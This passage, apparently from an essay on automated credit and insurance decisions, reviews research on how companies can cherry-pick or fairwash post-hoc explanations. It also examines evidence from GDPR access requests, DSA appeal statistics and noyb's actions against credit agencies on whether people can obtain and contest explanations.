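Counterfactual explanations leave even more room for choice. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in the German Credit data. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, ran ten counterfactual methods on one refused applicant from an Australian dataset. One method changed only the entry for her bank account, while another changed all 14 features, including her sex. By switching methods, the researchers could bring any feature into the explanation.

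An explanation can also depend on the choice of model. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on data about diabetes patients. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. In another test, they trained one model to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy and a second on randomly assigned diagnoses, so it had nothing real to learn. The SHAP explanations for the two were hard to tell apart, which makes a plausible explanation poor evidence that a model works.

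### When the two sides want different things

Having many explanations does little harm when everyone shares a goal. A data scientist debugging her employer's model can learn something from each one. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. A refused loan creates what they call an adversarial context, because the bank can expect the applicant to use the explanation against the bank.

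They argue that post-hoc explanations fail in such disputes. A complicated model has no single true reason for its output, since there is no mathematically unique way to divide the result among the features. Every method therefore relies on assumptions, and nobody can show that one reasonable method is more correct than another. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and the comparison data, so it can arrive at an explanation that suits it without doing anything an outsider could call wrong. An examiner could check whether the explanation matches the model only if she could run the model herself. In that case, they say, she should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly.

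The bank also has little to lose by giving a refused applicant false reasons, because it may never deal with that person again. Someone who regularly explains decisions to the same people would risk losing their trust.

This is a strong argument against relying on a bank's account of which factors mattered most, but a weaker one when the explanation contains facts the applicant can check. If the bank mentions two missed payments, she can dispute one of them, however the bank chose what to mention. The advice to test the decisions directly suits a regulator, but the applicant has only the letter. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment has since strengthened her right to an explanation in the EU, but it does not specify how a company should choose between several accurate explanations.

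Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan had already warned in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that explanations highlighting a few features give decision makers "unchecked power".

Goethals and colleagues survey ways a company could influence which explanation a person receives. It could switch to another method, adjust the settings, or rerun a method whose results vary until it gets a convenient explanation. They suggest that companies might do this to avoid liability, promote their own beliefs or increase profits. For example, a bank that doesn't want an applicant to reapply could tell her to change something difficult when an easier change would be enough. Such explanations can be technically correct. The survey does not measure how many companies do this.

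*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender who refuses a woman a loan. He tells her that he would have approved her with 10,000 euros more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, waits two years and receives the loan. She never learns that he would have approved her original application if she had been a man. The lender had said that he preferred explanations with as few changes as possible, so by his own standard he should have given her this one, which requires one change instead of two. The paper defines cherry-picking as giving an explanation that is not the best one by the provider's own criterion.

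#### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means using explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair. Researchers have shown in several settings that it is possible:

- According to Goethals and colleagues, Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2019 that a company could conceal a model's unfairness from the people it affects, who then have little basis for contesting a decision.
- Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer could conceal a model's bias from people who inspect it with LIME or SHAP.
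- Xin, Hooker and Huang showed in 2025, as Huang and Hooker recount, that an insurer could conceal from its board and regulators how a pricing model treats drivers of different ages.

These were demonstrations by researchers, so they do not reveal how common the practice is among companies.

### Do people notice?

People often accept a reason without examining it, at least when little is at stake. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues published an experiment in which an experimenter asked people at a photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% if she said she was in a rush. If she said it was "because I have to make copies", which gave them no information, 93% agreed. When she had 20 pages, 24% agreed whether she gave that empty reason or none at all, and 42% agreed if she said she was in a rush.

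Malin Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with software in 2019. They divided 30 people into three groups to use a food recommendation app. One group received real explanations, one received explanations that contained no information, and one received no explanations. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones, but with only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

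Selective explanations can influence people with relevant training. In a 2020 study by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, people with legal training were more willing to trust a bail decision model that used race when the explanation left race out.

False explanations can be convincing. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) reports a study in which 200 participants saw altered explanations of a program that classifies texts. The altered explanations fooled people, but software given enough domain knowledge could detect even minor alterations with more than 80% accuracy. In a later online experiment, 589 participants made an average of 20 judgements each about news headlines with help from an AI system. When the system wrongly called a headline true or false, adding a deceptive explanation misled participants more than the wrong answer alone. Explanations with faulty logic were less convincing.

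None of these participants had been refused anything. Someone who has just been refused a loan has more reason to be suspicious than someone reading headlines, and the result for the 20-page request suggests that people examine reasons more carefully when more depends on them. But suspicion only helps an applicant if she has something to check the explanation against.

Research on good explanations can also help people write misleading ones. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking Explainable AI* that companies could exploit what is known about which explanations people find satisfying. For example, most people prefer an explanation that selects a few causes, which makes it easy to leave others out.

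An explanation can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. Martens and colleagues describe an "illusion of understanding", in which people wrongly believe they understand how a model works. They imagine a judge who reads that a defendant's unstable job and criminal record were the most important features in a risk prediction. The judge rejects a plea agreement, although the model had predicted a low risk. The list of features was accurate, but the judge assumed that the important features counted against the defendant.

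### Are post-hoc explanations insincere?

In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) object to post-hoc explanations even when the company means well. They call methods such as LIME and SHAP "insincere-by-design" because these methods approximate a complicated model with a simple one and then present the simple model's reasons as the real ones.

They compare this to a prisoner asking a court clerk why the judge denied him parole. The clerk doesn't know. He looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner he was turned down because he hadn't earned one. The reason fits the data, but the judge may never have thought about diplomas, so spending a year earning one may not help the prisoner.

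In one hypothetical example, a law school uses a neural network to choose its students. According to a simple approximation of the network, offered as an explanation, an applicant who scores 175 on the admission test needs a grade average of about 3.0. The network actually requires at least 3.4, so an applicant who relied on the explanation would aim too low.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, argues that a decision needs a legitimate justification, which need not be the reason that produced it. On this view, a bank may tell an applicant that her income was too low if that is true and a proper ground for refusal. Babic and Cohen reply with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse. That may be a legitimate reason, but the judge never applies it to white defendants. Each sentence looks justified by itself, and the discrimination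 becomes visible only when the cases are compared. They add that people often can't identify their own motives, so the law can't demand that judges always report them. A developer, however, can choose a model whose reasons anyone can read.

Their reply to Hadfield is persuasive for anyone contesting a decision, because that person needs to know its actual basis. The comparison with the clerk is less fair. The clerk sees only one morning's results, while LIME tests the model itself and can match a simple model exactly. A counterfactual explanation is also a true statement about the model if someone has run the changed record through it and confirmed the result. The charge of insincerity fits best when a company presents a poor approximation as exact.

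Whether a misleading explanation is dishonest depends partly on what the company knew. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) describes a grey area between accidental error and deliberate deceit, where companies know a method's limits and ignore or exploit them. For example, two banks might both name income as the main reason for a refusal. One has always compared applicants with the people it approved. The other tried two baselines and kept the one that led to fewer complaints about its records. The banks' letters could be identical, so a recipient couldn't tell whether the baseline had been chosen to reduce complaints.

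### Four ways to limit the choice

#### Fixing the method in advance

A regulator could require banks to register their explanation method, settings and baseline before they refuse anyone. The bank that tried both baselines could then no longer pick whichever explanation suited it in each case. Hinns and colleagues favour such rules because cherry-picking is hard to detect afterwards. In their experiments, cherry-picking often affected the usual measures of quality less than ordinary variation between counterfactuals did. A company can also choose its criterion after seeing the results and then claim to have followed it all along.

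Registration doesn't prevent a bank from choosing a convenient baseline at the start and using it for everyone. The regulator could prescribe a baseline or require the bank to report results from two. With two, the loan applicant would see that her missed payments lowered her score by 15 points under one comparison and 18 under the other, and would be less likely to overlook them.

#### Giving auditors access

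An auditor who can run the model can find explanations that don't match it. Martens and colleagues give the example of a refusal that cites employment stability when the model doesn't use that factor. An auditor who also has the source code and training data can check whether the company set up its explanation method properly.

She still can't tell which of several accurate explanations is the right one. Hinns and colleagues warn that even if an explanation can be reproduced, the company may have withheld others. Bordt and colleagues point out that auditing large systems also takes a lot of staff and money. Martens and colleagues support proposals to require developers to tell regulators in advance how their explanations could cause harm, because recipients currently have to judge the quality of explanations themselves.

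#### Testing outcomes

Huang and Hooker recommend comparing a model's results across groups of real customers, for example by age or location, instead of relying on charts of how the model works. This can reveal discrimination that fairwashing hides, because changing the explanation doesn't change the results. The examiner should choose the test data so that the company can't select favourable cases.

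Outcome tests are much worse at finding mistakes about individuals. If the bank assigned a stranger's missed payment to one applicant in a thousand, its approval rates for men and women would hardly change. A difference between groups may also have a lawful cause, so someone still has to find out what produced it.

#### Using interpretable models

If people can read the model directly, the bank doesn't need an approximation, and the charge of insincerity no longer applies. Babic and Cohen accept that such models are sometimes less accurate and want lawmakers to address that trade-off openly. In lending, the loss of accuracy is often small.

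The invented bank's formula is already interpretable, but it still produced two different main reasons because the bank had to choose a baseline when it summarised the formula for the applicant. If it sent her the full calculation and the threshold, it would need no baseline. This works for three features, but a bank that used sixty would have to shorten the list for most readers, and would again have to decide what to leave out. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested them in disputes where the two sides' interests conflict.

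## Do people get useful answers and corrections when they ask?

People can ask about an automated decision only if they know software was involved, and a refusal letter may not mention it. CRIF, one of Austria's largest credit agencies, holds the names, birth dates and addresses of almost every adult in the country, according to the privacy group noyb. Phone companies, banks and energy suppliers buy its scores. CRIF rarely tells people it has a file on them, and argues that informing everyone would be too cumbersome.

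Journalists don't necessarily find out more. When reporters asked companies whether they used SCHUFA's historical data, only three said yes, PPC Land reports. Many others answered evasively, and several told the reporters to ask SCHUFA.

Many lenders also give refused borrowers little explanation. vzbv's *Fehlende Transparenz bei Kreditentscheidungen* (2025) describes a survey of 7,197 German adults in late 2024, of whom 101 had failed to get a loan or an instalment purchase in the previous two years. Of those 101, 40% said they had received no reason, and another 24% said they had received a reason they could not follow. With so few people, each figure could be off by about ten percentage points, and the survey predates the Dun & Bradstreet judgment of February 2025. One bank told a customer in writing that its overall rating depends on many criteria and can be negative even if no single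 criterion is decisive. That may well be true, since a score often adds up many criteria, but the bank could still have listed them.

### What happens when people ask

The most direct test is for real customers to send real requests. Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, recruited one customer at each of 26 home insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Between December 2018 and May 2021, the customers cited Article 15 of the GDPR and asked how automated decisions had set their premiums. Twenty-four insurers replied, a response rate of 92%, after anything from two hours to two and a half months. (The count leaves out two more Polish companies, where a contact form and a problem with identification got in the way.)

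The replies were much less impressive than the response rate:

| What the customer received | Insurers |
|---|---|
| No reply | 2 |
| A reply that named no pricing factor | 3 |
| A list of factors, without how they affect the price | 17 |
| An account of how at least one factor affects the price | 4 |

No reply covered every factor that probably went into the price. A typical Swedish insurer wrote that it considered where customers lived, their household size, their age, how long they had been with the company and how often they had made claims. It withheld the formula as critical business information. But two Danish insurers gave the exact price reductions in the customer's own calculation.

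Some insurers denied that the right applied. One in Finland argued that a price is an offer, not a decision, and another said that an employee made the final decision. Dexe and colleagues could not check these claims. They were confident of a violation in only three cases, all involving late or missing replies. A home insurance premium may not affect anyone significantly enough for the right to apply, so the study is better evidence of how companies respond to requests than of how often they break the law.

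Twelve customers of 11 German household insurers sent a standard request in spring 2021, with mixed results. One insurer never answered. When the customer phoned after two months, she learned that no employee read emails sent to the address it gave for data protection requests. Another insurer sent different answers to two customers who had made the same request. The most useful reply listed all the information used to set the premium and gave percentages for some of it, so the customer could see what she might change.

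Access requests that ask mainly for personal data, rather than the logic of a decision, also get uneven results. *Let My Data Go* (2026) reports that earlier studies got replies from 55% to 93% of companies. In the United States, Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data* (2026) found that a quarter of companies and a third of data brokers failed to fulfil requests under state privacy laws.

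Whether a reply counts as adequate depends heavily on who is judging. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) rates the process as satisfactory at nearly all the major online services it examined, although some replies were much easier to understand than others. noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) reports far worse results. Of 121 requests connected with noyb's cases since 2018, companies answered 16.5% properly and 53.7% incompletely, and ignored almost 30%. noyb pursues companies it suspects of breaking the law, so its figures probably overstate the problem. But its clients had lawyers to send reminders, which most people don't have.

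The Dun & Bradstreet judgment should have improved answers about automated decisions, but the evidence since then is mostly complaints and individual cases, which can't show whether it has. vzbv reports that between March and May 2026, people told German consumer advice centres that they had asked SCHUFA to explain their new scores and received general remarks or no reply. One man complained on 3 May that SCHUFA hadn't answered his letter from early April, when the one-month deadline had barely passed. The people who received only general remarks have a stronger complaint, because the court required an explanation of the individual result.

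### Can people use the answer?

Some philosophers doubt that lay people can make much use of explanations, and experiments partly support them. In 2018 Reuben Binns and colleagues tested four styles of explanation on invented cases, including loans and car insurance. The explanations showed how strongly each feature counted, stated what change would have altered the result, described a similar past case, or gave statistics about people in the same groups. When 325 participants each saw only one style, the style made no clear difference to how just they thought the decisions were. When 65 others saw all four, the style did make a difference, and they judged decisions explained by similar cases to be the least just. A refused applicant normally gets one letter, so her situation is closer to the first group's.

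Explanations can help people notice unequal treatment. In 2019 Jonathan Dodge and colleagues showed 160 people a model's predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. Some explanations covered an individual prediction, such as a statement that it would change if the defendant were of another race. These exposed unfair differences between cases better than descriptions of the whole model did.

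Noticing an error in a number may be harder. In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Participants who could see how the model worked were less able to detect and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A points table may therefore not make errors obvious. But a loan applicant may notice them more easily, because she knows how many payments she has missed, while the participants were pricing strangers' apartments.

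Other experiments measure whether a procedure feels fair. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues described loan decisions to 267 people in 2023. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. In 2020, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues had found that none of the appeal procedures they tested made social media moderation decisions seem fairer than having no appeal.

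People can trust empty and even deceptive explanations, so their feeling that they were treated fairly is weak evidence that they were. A better test would give people a mix of right and wrong decisions about themselves and count how many of the wrong ones they successfully appealed.

### What 165 million appeals can tell us

The largest set of figures on appeals comes from online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content, and to provide a way to complain. Software makes many, but not all, of these decisions. In late August 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contained 3,714,634,412 statements of reasons from the previous 180 days.

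By February 2026, users had appealed against 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms had reversed almost 50 million of them (30%). The reversal rate was closer to 40% in the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. If platforms had issued statements at the August 2026 rate throughout those two years, users would have appealed against about 1% of decisions. Platforms may have issued statements at a quite different rate, but appeals are clearly the exception.

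The reversal rate covers only the decisions people appeal, so it can differ from the error rate across all decisions. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. People appeal 100 of the removals, 30 of which were wrong. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they restore those 30 posts, so the reversal rate is 30% although the error rate is 10%.

Now suppose the platform wrongly removes 500 posts. Sixty of the people affected appeal, along with 40 whose posts were rightly removed, and the reviewers recognise only half of the 60 mistakes. The reversal rate is again 30%, but the error rate is 50%. To measure the error rate, independent reviewers would have to check a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody appealed against.

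Users can also take a dispute to a body independent of the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, and lists removed posts and suspended accounts among the disputes the centre accepts. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These disputes are an even more selective group than the internal appeals, because people had to know about the bodies and think a further attempt worthwhile. The bodies can't force a platform to comply with their decisions.

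Platforms can stop processing complaints from people who repeatedly file baseless ones. The largest platforms reported 1,654,304 suspensions for this reason in the second half of 2025, about 92% of them by YouTube. Some limit is reasonable with so many appeals, but a user who has lost several may hesitate to contest a wrong decision.

### Do human reviewers correct mistakes?

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms may not rely on automation alone to decide complaints. The reversals therefore suggest that human reviewers do overturn earlier decisions when someone complains, although the figures don't measure how much of the review is still automated.

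Staff who routinely review automated decisions may rarely change them. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. The software may usually have been right, but staff also had little time to question it.

Experts can follow wrong advice too. In an experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

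A study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff had other information about the family, which probably helped them notice when a score made no sense.

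Even when a human reviews a refusal, the applicant may not learn the reasons. In a case described by vzbv, software rejected a credit card application from a person with a regular income and no debts. The refusal letter mentioned the right to a personal review, so the person asked for one. The bank refused again without giving reasons and referred the applicant to a branch. The branch also refused and referred the applicant back to the same branch for further information.

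### Getting the record corrected

Sometimes people find the error and get it fixed without a proper explanation. heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent* reports that an energy company turned away an Austrian customer because of his score from the credit agency KSV1870. He had to get his electricity elsewhere. After some research, he discovered that the score was wrong, and he later received a better one.

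The official decision took longer. noyb filed a complaint for him in August 2024, and noyb (2025) announced in September 2025 that Austria's data protection authority had found the scoring unlawful. The authority also ordered both companies to provide a comprehensible explanation. But according to datenschutz notizen, it accepted that the energy company's automated refusal was necessary for entering into a contract. So the customer got a better score and an order for an explanation, but the energy company could keep refusing people automatically.

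Correcting a simple fact can cost money. According to vzbv, one man told a consumer advice centre that SCHUFA had wrongly recorded how long he had lived at his current address. SCHUFA has good reason to ask for proof before correcting such an entry, since people could lie about their address to gain points. But the man had to pay for the official certificate it required, and SCHUFA did not tell him where the entry came from.

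A regulator's decision may come too late to help with the original application. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026) describes a woman in Italy who filed a complaint on 5 January 2024 about how Deutsche Bank had handled information on her refused loan. The data protection authority adopted its decisions 33 months later, on 7 October 2026.

### Who can use these rights?

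Much of this evidence fits Edwards and Veale's objection that individual rights burden ordinary people. None of the 12 German insurance customers had used the right to information before. Most looked for the contact details in the wrong part of the website, and those confident with technology tended to find them faster. The customers had a ready-made letter to send, but someone with poor German, no computer or three jobs would have found the process harder still, and may be more likely to need credit or benefits.

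AI can make access requests easier to write, and people increasingly use it for this, according to *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator. A chatbot can cite the right legal article and explain an unfamiliar term in the reply, but it can't tell whether a bank left something out. More requests will also mean more work for companies. According to Mondaq, a ruling by the EU's highest court already allows them to refuse abusive requests.

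A stronger reply to the objection is that other people can act on what individuals learn. In 2025, 2,440 people asked CRIF for their data through noyb, and CRIF says it answered on 26 August. The files contained more than 28,000 scores. noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025) found that women averaged 547 and men 522, and that scores rose by about 2.6 points per year of age. As in the Apple Card inquiry, these patterns became visible only across many people's results.

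The participants volunteered, so their averages may differ from those of other Austrians, and a difference in averages doesn't show how much weight CRIF gives each feature. noyb described age as apparently the greatest influence in one part of its announcement and as a minor one in another. CRIF says its method is scientific and an excellent way to reduce the risk of default.

noyb applied for an injunction against CRIF in June 2026 and plans a class action for damages. It expects about 500 euros for each person if it wins. Participants have to register, but they pay a fee of 39 euros only if the case succeeds, out of their compensation. Austria's Supreme Court has since ruled in separate cases that credit agencies may not collect data from address publishers that process it for marketing, noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026) reports. This supports a central part of noyb's claim and could benefit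 people who have never heard of CRIF.

Regulators can also impose penalties that no individual could obtain. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reports a fine of 825 million euros against Uber over automated decisions, about 1,400 times the penalties the Amsterdam court ordered in the drivers' case. But regulators depend partly on people who ask questions and complain to find such violations. BEUC argues that better explanations would make complaints more specific, which would make enforcement easier.

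Collective action works best against a practice that affects many people in the same way, such as buying address data or averaging people's incomes, and does much less to correct a mistake in one person's file. If noyb won its case against a credit agency, the loan applicant might receive 500 euros, but the bank's file on her would still list another woman's missed payment until she or her adviser asked to see it.
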